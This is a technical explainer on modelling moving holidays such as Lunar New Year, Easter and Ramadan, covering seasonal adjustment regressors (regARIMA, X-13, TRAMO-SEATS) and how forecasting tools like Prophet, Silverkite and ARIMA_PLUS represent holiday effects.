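A widely used family of filters, which the US Census Bureau developed, estimates the seasonal part in four steps:

1. Average the 12 months or so around each month to get a rough trend.
2. Divide each figure by that trend.
3. Average the results for the same month over several neighbouring years, such as all the Januaries.
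4. Divide the original figures by these averages, estimate a better trend from the result and repeat.

The third step fails for a holiday that moves between months. Suppose a chain of shops sells 100 units in an ordinary month and 10 extra units over the 20 days before the Lunar New Year. In 2025, all 20 of those days fell in January. In 2026, four fell in January and 16 in February, and in 2027, 15 fall in January and five in February.

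Over the 19 years from 2009 to 2027, 71% of these pre-holiday days fell in January and 29% in February. A long-run average would therefore assign 7.1 of the extra units to every January and 2.9 to every February:

| | Share of the 20 days | Actual sales | Sales minus the monthly average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.00 | 110 | 102.9 |
| February 2025 | 0.00 | 100 | 97.1 |
| January 2026 | 0.20 | 102 | 94.9 |
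| February 2026 | 0.80 | 108 | 105.1 |
| January 2027 | 0.75 | 107.5 | 100.4 |
| February 2027 | 0.25 | 102.5 | 99.6 |

Underlying sales are 100 throughout, yet the adjusted figures rise by 11% between January and February 2026.

### The holiday regressor

The usual remedy is a holiday regressor, which William Bell and Steven Hillmer proposed for Easter in 1983. It equals the share of a holiday window that falls in a month, minus that month's long-run average share:

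H_t = (window days in month t / all window days) − long-run average for that calendar month

For the 20 days before the Lunar New Year, the January values are 1.00 − 0.71 = +0.29 in 2025, −0.51 in 2026 and +0.04 in 2027. The February values are the same size with the opposite sign.

Subtracting the average keeps the holiday adjustment from changing the overall level of the series. It also leaves the regular part of the effect, such as the 7.1 extra units in a typical January, for the seasonal filter to remove. Findley, Monsell and Hou (2012) write in *Stock Series Holiday Regressors Generated from Flow Series Holiday Regressors* that a forecaster who only wants to predict the original series can use the plain shares.

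### Estimating the effect before the filter runs

Agencies estimate the size of the holiday effect, β, with a regression such as:

log Y_t = β × H_t + other calendar terms + z_t

Here z_t is the rest of the series, including its trend and seasonal pattern. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors in different months are unrelated, which is false for a series with a trend. The programs therefore describe z_t with a seasonal ARIMA model, the type used for Eid in East Kalimantan. The model usually works with differences from the previous month and from the same month a year earlier. The combination of regression and ARIMA is called regARIMA.

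The shop example, worked in units instead of logarithms, shows how year-on-year differences identify β. Between January 2025 and January 2026, sales fell by 8 units and the regressor fell by 0.80, so β is 8 / 0.80 = 10. The holiday adjustment then adds 10 × 0.51 = 5.1 units to January 2026, raising sales from 102 to 107.1. Subtracting the seasonal average of 7.1 leaves the correct figure of 100. The long-run average share cancels out of the year-on-year difference, so a slightly different average would not change β.

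Real data contain noise, so the program needs data from more than two Januaries. It also has to estimate the holiday effect before it looks for outliers. Otherwise, Roberts and White warn, it will typically mark Chinese figures for January and February as outliers, as happened with China's consumer prices. Once it has removed the holiday effects and outliers, it extends the series with forecasts and runs the seasonal filter.

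Several programs follow this sequence. The Bank of Spain's TRAMO-SEATS uses TRAMO for the regression and SEATS for the filter. SEATS derives its filter from the ARIMA model fitted to each series, while the Census Bureau's filters are moving averages with preset weights. The Bureau's X-13ARIMA-SEATS offers both kinds of filter, as does JDemetra+, which many European agencies use.

Roberts and White compared the Census Bureau's default filter with SEATS on 13 Chinese series and found that neither was consistently better. For fixed-asset investment, the default filter left a yearly pattern in the adjusted data and SEATS did not. A smoother trend setting removed most of that pattern.

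### Windows before, during and after a holiday

A single window gives every day in it the same effect. This fits the Lunar New Year poorly, because factories speed up before the holiday, close during it and return to normal gradually afterwards. Lin and Liu (2002), in *Modeling Lunar Calendar Holiday Effects in Taiwan*, therefore used up to three regressors, one for each phase, each with its own β.

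The standard Easter regressor covers only the days before Easter Sunday. In countries where Easter Monday is a holiday, it helps to use separate regressors for the days before the long weekend and for the weekend itself. In *Issues in Estimating Easter Regressors Using RegARIMA Models with X-12-ARIMA*, Findley, Wills and Monsell tried this on Australian retail sales, with one regressor for the six days before Good Friday and another for Good Friday to Easter Monday. This model fitted clearly better than any single-window version because Australians shop more before the long weekend and less during it.

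The analyst must also choose the length of each window. Models with different windows are not special cases of one another, so the usual test for adding a variable does not apply. *Modeling and Model Selection for Moving Holidays* applies two other methods to Easter, Labor Day and Thanksgiving in the United States.

The first is an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Later studies mostly use a version called AICC:

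AICC = −2 × log L + 2p / (1 − (p + 1)/N)

L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, p is the number of estimated parameters and N is the number of observations after differencing. Lower scores are better.

The second is a comparison of forecast errors. The analyst fits each model to the data up to a given month, forecasts a later month and repeats this through the series, adding up the squared errors. A graph of the difference between two models' running totals shows whether one forecasts better throughout the series or has a lower total because of a single month.

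For Taiwan's unemployment rate, Lin and Liu compared four versions of the model:

| Days in the windows before and after the holiday | AICC |
|---|---|
| No holiday terms | −155.6 |
| 3 | −188.9 |
| 7 | −198.5 |
| 15 | −228.2 |

The 15-day version also had by far the smallest errors one month ahead and did no worse than the others 12 months ahead. A long window makes sense here because employers in Taiwan pay annual bonuses before the holiday, so people who want a new job often wait until after the holiday to leave.

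Lin and Liu then adjusted four overlapping stretches of the series separately. They counted a month as unstable if its estimated change from the month before differed by more than three percentage points between stretches. The holiday terms reduced the number of unstable months from 19 to 11 out of 116. The number fell from 13 to 2 in January to March but rose from 6 to 9 in the rest of the year.

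The best holiday window varied across the other nine series. For average wages it was seven days before and after the holiday, while exports and imports needed only a 30-day window beforehand. The stock market index had no detectable holiday effect. Nannies' pay, which rises at three festivals, remained hard to model even with terms for all three, and the program still marked 17 further months as outliers.

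Roberts and White let the program choose each of the three windows separately, from two to 20 days. This makes 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 combinations for each series. Some of the results were:

| Chinese series | Days before | Days during | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Exports | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Power generation | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Retail sales | 10 | 16 | 3 |

These lengths are best read as rough descriptions of when activity changes. The 19-day "during" window for exports, for example, is much longer than the seven-day public holiday. Some of the variation between series may also be chance, because the data contained at most 15 Lunar New Years and AICC does not penalize searching thousands of window lengths, since each combination has the same number of parameters. But fixing the middle window at seven days usually made little difference to the adjusted figures.

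### Inventories and other month-end figures

Sales and exports are flows, meaning amounts that build up over a month. Inventories are a stock, a level measured at one moment, such as the last day of the month. A stock is the running total of past flows, so Findley, Monsell and Hou made its holiday regressor a running total too:

H_stock(month j) = H(January) + H(February) + … + H(month j)

For the 20-day window in 2026, this gives −0.51 at the end of January and −0.51 + 0.51 = 0 at the end of February. The January value is negative because only a fifth of the pre-holiday sales had taken place by then, so shops had more goods left than at the same point in 2025. The February value is zero because the pre-holiday period is over by the end of that month in every year, so its date no longer affects how many goods are left.

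A selection procedure found a Lunar New Year effect in 18 of 25 Taiwanese inventory series from 2000 to 2010. Among the series with percentage effects, the holiday raised inventories by an average of 4.7% in the most affected month. In US manufacturing, only 13 of 122 inventory series had an Easter effect, and the comparable average was 0.95%.

The holiday terms reduced one-month-ahead forecast errors in 15 of the 18 Taiwanese series. For beverages, errors in the affected months were 2.3 times as large without them. But the forecast test covered only three Lunar New Years, and the researchers had chosen the windows using data from the whole period, including the test years, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. After inspecting graphs of the adjusted series, the researchers advised against holiday adjustment for four of the 18.

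This method does not work for Ramadan because it relies on each civil year containing the whole holiday window exactly once, so that the running total returns to zero. A civil year can contain parts of two Ramadans, or two Eids, as 2000 did.

### Working days in Turkey

*Deseasonalizing Turkish Macroeconomic Data* (Aruoba and Alper, 2001) found that ordinary seasonal adjustment left patterns linked to Ramadan and the religious holidays in some of the Turkish series it examined. Turkey's statistical office now deals with this by counting working days. *The Calculation of Composite Calendar Regressors Including Moving Holidays in Türkiye* (Tüzen, Gökçin and Yiğit, 2023), written by staff at the office, defines the calendar regressor as the actual number of working days in a month minus the number expected in the long run.

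In July 2022, the Feast of Sacrifice took up 4.5 days, two of which fell on a weekend. There was also a national holiday on Friday 15 July. The calculation is:

- Adding 10 weekend days, 4.5 feast days and one national holiday gives 15.5 days off, but this counts two days twice. The correct total is 13.5.
- July therefore had 31 − 13.5 = 17.5 working days.
- The expected number is 31 × 5/7 × (1 − 8/354.37) × (1 − 1/31) = 20.94. The three factors remove weekends, the eight days of religious holidays in each Islamic year and the national holiday.
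- The regressor is 17.5 − 20.94 = −3.44.

Separate variables for weekends and holidays would count the overlapping days twice. According to JDemetra+'s *Handling of specific holidays*, the program's long-run corrections ignore the chance that two holidays, such as May Day and Ascension Day, share a date, because this happens too rarely to matter much. A religious feast that lasts several days overlaps with a weekend far more often.

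Tüzen and colleagues use a formula for the long-run average because holiday counts vary even between full cycles of the Islamic calendar. September contained 21 days of religious holidays from 1974 to 2005 but 16 from 1984 to 2015, and the formula gives 19.

The researchers also forecast food production in 2021 with a model fitted to data from 2010 to 2020. Adding the working-day regressor reduced the typical error in the level of production by about 42%. The comparison covers only one year. The regressor also includes weekends and national holidays, so moving holidays account for only part of the gain. The researchers had chosen this regressor from ten candidates using data that included 2021.

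The office chose a candidate that matched the previous year's choice and whose statistical significance changed less as it shortened the series, even though another candidate had higher average significance. The office reviews its calendar terms every year and tries to avoid unnecessary changes, because each change revises figures that people are already using.

### Cash in circulation in Pakistan

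People in Pakistan hold more cash before the Eid holidays and less afterwards. Riazuddin and Khan (2005), in *Detection and Forecasting of Islamic Calendar Effects in Time Series Data*, measured this for the country's central bank with monthly data from July 1972 to June 2001. Cash in circulation is a stock, but they modelled its monthly growth, which is a flow and so avoids the running-total problem. They estimated how much a civil month's growth would change if it coincided exactly with each of four Islamic months:

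| Islamic month | Main event | Effect on monthly growth in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Ramadan | Fasting, and shopping before Eid al-Fitr | +4.1% |
| Shawwal | Begins with Eid al-Fitr | −4.4% |
| Dhul-Hijja | Pilgrimage and Eid al-Adha | +1.9% |
| Muharram | Mourning for Ashura | −4.1% |

When an Islamic month spans two civil months, each civil month gets a proportional share of the effect. December 2001 contained the second half of Ramadan and the first half of Shawwal, so the two effects almost cancelled out, leaving a change of −0.2%. A single "Ramadan month" variable would have predicted a rise.

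The evidence for these effects is strong. A test of whether all four Islamic months could be left out gave a statistic of 127, far above the 13.3 needed for significance at the 1% level, and the data cover 30 Ramadans, which fell in almost every season. *Detection and Forecasting of Islamic Calendar Effects in Time Series Data*, by Bukhari, Jalil and Rao, later reached similar results with data up to 2010.

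The evidence on forecasting is weaker. In a test on the last two years of data, the average error was 0.026 in logarithms, or about 2.6% of the cash in circulation. The paper also reports a percentage error of 0.504, but this is a percentage of the logarithm, which makes the error look much smaller than it was. The paper does not compare the model with one that leaves out the Islamic months, so the test does not show how much they improved the forecasts.

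Another option is to convert the data to the Islamic calendar. Riazuddin's *Construction and Seasonal Patterns of Islamic Hijri Calendar Monthly Time Series* does this with 33 years of Pakistani consumer prices. Ramadan then falls in the same month every year, but harvests and civil holidays no longer do, so the analyst still has to model two calendars.

### China's combined January and February figures

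The simplest way to deal with the Lunar New Year is to treat January and February as one period. In its *Regular Press Release Calendar of NBS in 2026*, the National Bureau of Statistics of China said it would not release January figures in February for several series, including industrial output, energy production, fixed-asset investment and retail sales. The bureau published its economic report for both months, *National Economy Got off to a Robust and Promising Start* (2026), on 16 March. Industrial output for the two months was 6.3% higher than a year earlier, according to the bureau's *Industrial Production Operation from January to February 2026*.

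Combining January and February avoids a misleading comparison between a January with the holiday and one without it. In Roberts and White's separate monthly figures for power generation, which run to February 2014, annual growth tended to jump in January and drop in February when the holiday moved from January one year to February the next.

But combining the months also removes the information needed to estimate the holiday effect. Their shares of the 20-day window add up to 1 every year, whether they are 1.00 and 0.00 or 0.20 and 0.80, so the regressor for the combined period is always zero. Roberts and White therefore could not estimate a Lunar New Year effect for industrial output or investment. They gave each month half of the total and adjusted only for ordinary seasonality.

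Some analysts average January and February even when separate figures exist. They then have to wait for the February data before they can assess January, and the average misses effects that continue into March. In 2007, Lunar New Year fell on 18 February, and annual growth in exports adjusted this way fell sharply in March. The fall was smaller when Roberts and White used their three windows, which extend into March.

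The same problem could affect comparisons between 2025 and 2026. Counting from Lunar New Year's Day, the "during" and "after" windows for exports last 39 days in total. Eight of those days fell in March in 2025, compared with 27 in 2026. The combined January and February figure therefore included most of the slow return to normal in 2025, but much less of it in 2026. Whether this raised or lowered measured growth depends on how exports behave in each phase. The window lengths come from data that end in early 2014.

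### How many years of data an agency needs

Large Easter effects need less data than one might expect. Findley, Wills and Monsell added artificial Easter effects to 30 simulated monthly series and counted how often the Census Bureau's program missed them. The results for an eight-day window were:

| Years of data | Series with a 3% effect missed | Series with a 1% effect missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
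| 6 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| 8 | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| 10 | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| 12 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Adding the Easter term reduced the typical error in the adjusted March and April figures from about 1.5% to 0.4% when the Easter effect was 3% and four years of data were available.

The results for the 1% effect depend heavily on a few unusual months. Ten years of data did worse than eight partly because the longer period included an odd value in March 1993. In another test, the researchers added two moderate shocks, in April 2000 and March 2002, to series with no Easter effect. The shocks were too small for the program's automatic outlier check to catch, and the program then found a false Easter effect in 23 of the 30 series.

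These simulations are also easier than real data because the holiday effect was the same every year. If a holiday's effect varies from year to year, four occurrences give a much less precise estimate of its average, as the calculation for three Ramadans showed. The effect of Ramadan also has to be separated from seasonal effects, which can take decades of data.

Over such a long period, however, the effect can change. In 2000 China extended the Lunar New Year holiday from one day to three, and in practice to a week. Roberts and White saw such a large change in the seasonal pattern that they discarded all earlier data.

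The standard method adapts poorly to such changes because β is a single number for the whole training window. The seasonal filter averages over a few neighbouring years, so its estimates can shift gradually. Lin and Liu reported that both the seasonal and the holiday effects on Taiwan's unemployment rate had shrunk since the mid-1990s. But with a fixed β, the estimated holiday effect can change only because the dates change, so the shrinking seasonal effect is better evidence of a real change in behaviour.

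### Revisions and forecasts

Seasonal filters work best when they can use data from both before and after a month. For the latest months, the program uses its own forecasts in place of future data, and the adjusted figures change once the real data arrive. Roberts and White measured the average difference between the first and final adjusted figures. With the Census Bureau's filter, it was 0.1% for Chinese consumer prices, 0.6% for power generation and 1.5% for exports. A first estimate that exports rose by 1% in a month could therefore easily become a fall after revision.

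A forecasting model trained or tested on adjusted data may have smaller errors in a back-test than it would have had in live use. The adjusted figure for January 2024 that one downloads today depends partly on data from 2025 and 2026, which nobody had in early 2024. Using the figures as the agency first published them avoids this problem, as does repeating the adjustment at each step with only the data available at the time.

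The regression can forecast, since its holiday inputs depend on dates that are mostly known in advance. But choosing the holiday window by AICC favours models with small one-month-ahead errors, and Findley, Monsell and Hou point out that AICC has no direct link to accuracy further ahead. For Taiwan's manufacturing inventory ratio, leaving out the holiday terms made one-month-ahead errors in January and February 3.3 times as large. At 12 months ahead, however, the model without holiday terms had errors about 15% smaller across all months. The 12-month comparison includes only two Lunar New Years, so the result may be partly chance, but a shop that orders its New Year stock a year early would need to test its model's 12-month-ahead forecasts.

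## How forecasting models represent holidays

A seasonal adjustment program estimates a holiday's effect on a whole month, but a shop or an electricity company needs a forecast for each day or hour of the holiday's next occurrence. Its software must therefore turn the holiday's dates into inputs for those days. The table shows four ways to do this in daily data for a 30-day Ramadan.

| Method | Effects to estimate | Assumption |
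|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no variable | 1 | Every fasting day has the same effect |
| A smooth curve with three waves | 7 | The effect changes gradually during the month |
| A separate effect for each day | 30 | The tenth day of the fast has the same effect every year |
| Treat each day as a weekend day | 0 | People behave as they do at weekends |

With only three past Ramadans, a method with many effects can follow the data closely but has little evidence for each one.

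### Yes-or-no variables in Prophet

Prophet is a free forecasting program from Facebook. As Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, describe it, the program treats a series as a sum:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε(t)

Here g is the trend, s contains the weekly and yearly patterns, h is the effect of holidays and ε is what remains. The analyst supplies a list of holiday names and dates, and the program gives each holiday i its own effect, κ_i:

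h(t) = κ_1 × (t is in holiday 1) + κ_2 × (t is in holiday 2) + …

This assumes that a holiday has the same effect each time it occurs. It also assumes that different holidays have independent effects, which add up when two holidays coincide.

An analyst can enter Ramadan into Prophet in two ways. If the analyst lists all 30 dates under one name, Prophet estimates a single effect, κ, for the whole month. If the analyst lists only the first date and adds a window of 29 further days, Prophet estimates 30 values of κ, one for each day, because it treats every day in a window as a separate holiday.

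Taylor and Letham tested Prophet on the number of events that people created on Facebook each day. Its errors were smaller than those of four automatic methods at every lead time up to 180 days. The test provides little evidence about moving holidays, since the clearest holiday effect in that series is the dip around the fixed dates of Christmas and New Year. Prophet is still available, but according to GitLink's copy of the project's introduction, it has been in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, with no new features planned.

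### Smooth curves in Silverkite

The forecasting model Silverkite, from LinkedIn, draws a curve across the holiday. Hosseini, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A flexible forecasting model for production systems*, build it from waves that exist only inside the holiday window. For an occurrence that starts at time t_i and lasts for a length l, the inputs are:

sin(2πk(t − t_i)/l) and cos(2πk(t − t_i)/l), for k = 1, 2, …, K

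The waves are zero outside the window. The model fits a weight for each wave and applies the same resulting curve every time the holiday occurs. With K = 3, six numbers describe the shape of a whole month. The waves average zero over the window, so they cannot lower the month's overall level. That requires a yes-or-no variable, which brings the total to seven numbers.

The curve has the same value at both ends of the window because each wave completes a whole number of cycles. This is a poor fit for the Lunar New Year, when a shopping rush comes before the holiday and a slow recovery follows it, and for a window that runs from the first fast to Eid. Extending the window into ordinary days on both sides mostly solves the problem, since the effect should be close to zero at each end.

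If a model fits three waves to a 30-day window, the shortest wave is ten days long. The curve can follow a gradual change during Ramadan but would smooth out a jump on the last two days. Adding waves would let the curve follow the jump more closely, but the model would have to estimate more numbers from the same few Ramadans.

### Separate days in ARIMA_PLUS

ARIMA_PLUS is a forecasting system in BigQuery, Google's cloud database. It treats each day of a long holiday as a "sub-holiday", so a week-long Thanksgiving becomes seven holidays. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ARIMA_PLUS*, estimate the effects in three steps:

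1. Mark every value in a holiday window as missing, and fill the gaps with estimates of what would have happened without the holiday.
2. Subtract the filled values from the actual ones to get a raw effect for each day.
3. Smooth the raw effects for the same day of the holiday across years.

Like the seasonal adjustment programs, it does this before it looks for outliers. For a typical one-day holiday, the window also includes the day before and the day after.

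A three-day gap is easy to fill, but a month-long one is much harder, especially for electricity demand in spring, when the weather changes quickly. Any error in the filled values becomes an error in the estimated effect of Ramadan.

The method also requires a holiday to have the same length every year. Ramadan lasted 30 days in 2024, 29 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. If an analyst entered it as a 30-day holiday, the 30th day in 2025 would be Eid al-Fitr, and the program would estimate a single effect from that feast and the last fasting days of 2024 and 2026.

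When holidays overlap, ARIMA_PLUS adds the largest positive effect to the most negative one. Cheng and colleagues reason that people can use a day off only once, so two holidays on the same day should not double the spending. Suppose the Lunar New Year adds 30 units to a Malaysian supermarket's daily sales and shopping for Ramadan adds 20. When both apply, ARIMA_PLUS predicts an increase of 30, while Prophet, which sums the effects, predicts 50. Prophet's estimate is probably better, because the extra sales come mostly from different customers. The ARIMA_PLUS rule makes more sense for two public holidays that close the same offices.

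### Treating a holiday as a Sunday

The simplest method changes the day of the week. If M is the usual level for each hour and weekday, the forecast is:

forecast(t) = M[hour of t, W(t)]

where W(t) is Sunday on a holiday and the actual weekday otherwise. The model needs no past occurrences of the holiday, because it learns from about 52 Sundays a year. The assumption is plausible for a one-day holiday that closes offices. It is poor for Ramadan, when many offices open for shorter hours and meals move into the night. In Saudi Arabia, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday, a forecaster would have to use one of those days instead.

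In *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) ran a research experiment with nine hourly datasets on energy, transport, traffic and water. Their simple baseline counted public holidays as Sundays and averaged values from the same hour and weekday over roughly the previous 11 months. Another baseline repeated the previous week.

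| Baseline | MASE on holidays | MASE on other days |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the previous week | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Average by hour and weekday, holidays as Sundays | 1.54 | 1.09 |

The average was worse on ordinary days, probably because it adapts slowly to recent changes, but it nearly halved the error on holidays, likely because of the Sunday rule.

A forecaster can also treat holidays as an eighth day of the week, or distinguish a holiday on a Monday from one on a Tuesday. This last, most detailed version gave larger holiday errors than either simpler one in all four pretrained models that Kreusel and colleagues tested. With less than a year of past data, each combination of weekday and holiday had very few examples.

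### Ziel's comparison of 31 methods

Ziel compared 31 ways of handling public holidays in forecasts of German electricity demand. Most differed in how they grouped holidays with a fixed date, such as Christmas, and those with a fixed weekday, such as Easter Monday. According to Kreusel and colleagues' summary, modelling holidays reduced the forecast error by more than 80% on holidays and by about 10% on ordinary days. Dividing holidays into finer groups did not consistently improve the forecasts.

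The improvement on ordinary days probably arises because many models forecast from recent demand. If yesterday was a holiday but is not marked as one, such a model treats yesterday's low demand as a sign that today's will be low too. Unmarked holidays can also distort the model's estimates for ordinary Mondays or Thursdays.

A small improvement on many days adds up. In the earlier example, a model has an error of 2% on 355 ordinary days and 12% on 10 special days. Reducing the ordinary-day error by 10% and the special-day error by 80% would lower the annual average from 2.3% to 1.8%. Ordinary days would account for more than two-fifths of that reduction.

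The result is good evidence that models of national electricity demand should include public holidays. It is weaker evidence about other holidays and other quantities. German public holidays last a day, close most workplaces, and stay in the same season even when their dates move. In the Danish study of district heating, including holiday dates reduced the error on holidays by only about 5%, though most of those holidays were school holidays.

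Other researchers have grouped holidays by season, separated national from regional ones, or added categories for the days before and after a holiday and for "bridge days", the working days between a holiday and a weekend. Xie and Chien (2016), of the software company SAS, attribute the larger average errors on holidays to short history and varying demand patterns. Adding categories helps with the varying patterns but leaves less history for each one.

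### How a prior shrinks the holiday effect

An estimate from three occurrences can be badly wrong by chance. Prophet limits this risk with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which effects are plausible before any data are considered. The prior for each κ is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v². By default, Prophet then finds the single most probable set of values given both the prior and the data (Shapiro and Panvelwala, 2026, *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*).

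The consequence is easiest to derive for one holiday, with the trend and the seasonal pattern held fixed. Subtracting them from the data leaves an observed effect, y_i, for each of the n past occurrences. Suppose each y_i equals the true effect κ plus noise with variance s². The most probable κ is the one that minimises:

Σ (y_i − κ)² / (2s²) + κ² / (2v²)

The first term penalises a poor fit to the data and the second penalises a large effect. Setting the derivative to zero gives n(ȳ − κ)/s² = κ/v², where ȳ is the average observed effect. The estimate is therefore:

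κ̂ = ȳ × n / (n + s²/v²)

The table shows how much of the observed effect remains.

| Past occurrences | s is a tenth of v | s equals v | s is twice v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 75% | 43% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% | 71% |

If the lunch supplier's sales fell by 150 on each of three past occurrences of a holiday, and s equals v, the model would predict a fall of only 112.5, so it would forecast 87.5 lunches on a day when the firm sells 50.

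Whether shrinkage helps depends on the size of the true effect. The plain average of n observations has an expected squared error of s²/n. The shrunken estimate varies less by chance but is too close to zero, and its expected squared error is smaller only if:

κ² < 2v² + s²/n

With three occurrences and s = v = 50 lunches, shrinkage reduces the typical error only for effects smaller than about 76 lunches. It lowers the error from 29 lunches to 22 for a minor festival with no real effect, but raises it from 29 to 43 for a fall of 150. The prior therefore reduces false effects at small holidays but underestimates the largest falls, where errors are often the most expensive.

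Most Prophet users will not lose a quarter of the holiday effect unless they change the settings. *Seasonality, holiday effects, and regressors*, a copy of Prophet's documentation on notebook.community, says the default prior provides "very little regularization". The default is therefore closer to the first column of the table and offers little protection against noise.

The documentation shows what a tighter prior does, using the logarithm of daily views of the Wikipedia page of Peyton Manning, an American football player. The data include 14 of Manning's playoff dates, three of which were Super Bowls. Reducing the prior's scale from 10 to 0.05 lowered the effect of the Super Bowl, the holiday with fewer occurrences, from 1.23 to 0.96, but barely changed the playoff effect, which fell from 1.22 to 1.21.

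Tightening the prior on Ramadan alone can also shift part of the Ramadan dip into the yearly curve, because Prophet fits the holiday effects and the yearly pattern together and the tighter prior penalizes a large Ramadan effect. That part of the dip then stays on the old dates when Ramadan moves.

Taylor and Letham doubt that a typical series is long enough to choose even the trend and seasonal settings by testing different values on past data. A holiday with three occurrences provides far less data for choosing its prior this way.

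### Pooling similar cases

A better starting point than zero is often the average effect in similar cases. Suppose a chain opens a new branch that has been through only n Ramadans. A pooled estimate for that branch is:

κ̂_branch = w × ȳ_branch + (1 − w) × κ_all, where w = n / (n + s²/v²)

Here κ_all is the average effect across all branches and v² is now the variance between branches. If sales fell by 130 at the new branch in its only Ramadan, sales typically fall by 150 elsewhere, and s = v, then the estimate is a fall of 140. Shrinking towards zero would have given a fall of 65.

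The formula assumes the new branch is like a random draw from the others. In a city where only 30% of customers fast, the true fall would be 45 lunches. Even if the branch recorded exactly that fall in its first Ramadan, the pooled estimate would be 97.5 lunches. When the forecaster knows the share of customers who fast, multiplying the effect by that share is better than assuming all cities are alike. Pooling also cannot average out an event that affected every branch in the same year.

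Pooling data from similar products works if the holiday affects them in the same way. During Ramadan, a caterer may sell fewer lunches but more evening meals, and an average across both could show no effect.

A model can also pool evidence across similar holidays, as in the Wikipedia example. The three Super Bowls are also on the list of playoff dates, so the Super Bowl term measures only the extra effect beyond that of a normal playoff game. The tighter prior reduced this extra effect by 22%, but the total effect of a Super Bowl fell by only 11%, from 2.45 to 2.17. A forecaster could similarly give Eid al-Fitr and Eid al-Adha one shared effect and a smaller correction for each.

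Holidays that share a single effect in a model have to match in timing as well as in kind. In the study of cash in Pakistan, the month of Eid al-Fitr lowered monthly growth in cash, while the month of Eid al-Adha raised it. Eid al-Fitr falls on the first day of its Islamic month and Eid al-Adha on the tenth, so more of the cash withdrawals before Eid al-Adha fall in the same month as the feast. A single effect for "a month with an Eid" would be wrong for both. Counting the days before and after each feast would make them easier to compare.

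### Copying the same lunar day

A forecaster can also predict the tenth day of the next Ramadan from the tenth day of earlier ones. ARIMA_PLUS does something similar by smoothing each sub-holiday across years. The method captures gradual changes during the month, such as the increase in shopping before Eid, without a hand-chosen curve.

Copying the sales themselves would be a mistake, because an Islamic year is four or five days longer than 50 weeks and the weekday changes. Ramadan began on a Saturday in 2025 and a Wednesday in 2026. Suppose the lunch firm normally sells 100 lunches on a Saturday and 200 on a Wednesday, and the fast reduces both by 75%. The firm sold 25 on the first day of Ramadan in 2025. Copying that figure gives a forecast of 25 for the first day in 2026, when actual sales are 50. Copying the ratio to a normal day gives the right answer:

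forecast(t) = B(t) × average of (Y / B on the same lunar day in earlier years)

B is the forecast for that date if it were an ordinary day, and Y is the actual value. This assumes that the holiday has the same proportional effect on every weekday and in every season, which may not hold when Ramadan falls in summer.

Hourly forecasts must also account for sunset, when people break the fast, because its clock time changes as Ramadan moves through the year. A model that always places the evening meal's effect at 18:00 will gradually get the hour wrong. Measuring hours from sunset keeps the effect aligned with the meal, though office hours still follow the clock.

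Matching from the start of a holiday also fails when its length changes, as it did when China lengthened the Lunar New Year break.

### Interaction terms

An interaction term lets the size of the holiday effect depend on something else. A simple version for temperature and weekends is:

effect(t) = H(t) × (κ + γ × temperature + δ × weekend)

H(t) is 1 during the holiday and 0 otherwise. The coefficient γ is the change in the holiday effect per degree of temperature, and δ is the change at weekends. The temperature term is linear, an assumption that may be reasonable within the range of past data. With no summer fast in recent data, a forecast for one would depend almost entirely on that assumption.

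Prophet can also use a separate weekly or daily pattern when a condition is true. The documentation's example is a weekly pattern for the American football season, when views of Peyton Manning's Wikipedia page jump on Sundays and Mondays. An electricity company could define a daily pattern for Ramadan, so that the forecast could fall in the afternoon and rise at night. Even three Ramadans provide about 90 days of data, so a model can learn the average daily pattern fairly well if it changes little from year to year.

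Hosseini and colleagues recommend ridge regression for models with many interactions. It penalises large coefficients, much as Prophet's prior does, which reduces the risk of learning a pattern from noise. But a combination that has occurred only once, such as severe cold at Christmas, provides the least evidence, so the penalty removes most of its estimated effect. The model then roughly adds the normal Christmas effect to the normal effect of cold, even though the combined effect may be different.

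### Wider prediction intervals

When there is too little evidence for a precise forecast, the model should at least show the uncertainty. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%.

Suppose the lunch firm's forecasts have a typical error of 10 lunches on ordinary days, while the effect of a one-day festival varies by about 30 lunches from year to year. On ordinary days, a 95% interval is about 20 lunches either side of the forecast. For the festival, the forecaster must include both next year's deviation and the error in an average of three past years:

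√(30² + 30²/3) = 34.6

This gives an interval of about 68 lunches on either side of the forecast. If the firm has to estimate the 30 from the same three years, the interval grows to about 149 on either side, because three values are a poor guide to how much the effect varies. A forecast of 50 lunches, give or take 149, is of little use for deciding how many to make, but it gives the firm a reason to keep its plans flexible.

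Many programs give much narrower holiday intervals. By default, Prophet estimates a single value for each holiday effect and leaves the uncertainty in that value out of the interval. Full Bayesian estimation, an optional and slower method, includes that uncertainty. But the standard model still assumes the true effect is the same every year and the remaining noise is no larger on holidays. ARIMA_PLUS calculates its intervals from the errors left after removing holiday effects and uses a single variance for the whole series, so holidays don't widen its intervals.

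Silverkite can estimate the spread of errors separately for holidays. When a category has too few errors, 20 or fewer in Hosseini and colleagues' example, it uses the interval from one of the more variable categories. This precaution is sensible, but it counts observations instead of occurrences of the holiday. In hourly data, a one-day holiday produces 24 errors, so it passes the limit after one year, even though all 24 may share a cause. A safer rule would count occurrences and use errors from years the model was not fitted on.

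### Where the dates come from

All of these methods need the right dates. According to the Prophet documentation, users must list every occurrence of a holiday in both the historical data and the forecast period. If the future dates are missing, Prophet forecasts them as ordinary days.

Many users rely on ready-made lists of holiday dates. Prophet's Python version takes its dates from a separate package called holidays, which Kreusel and colleagues also used. According to the documentation, the R version stores dates from 1995 to 2044 in a file inside the program. A stored file can be out of date if a government changes a holiday after the release, or announces the days off only a few months ahead, as China does.

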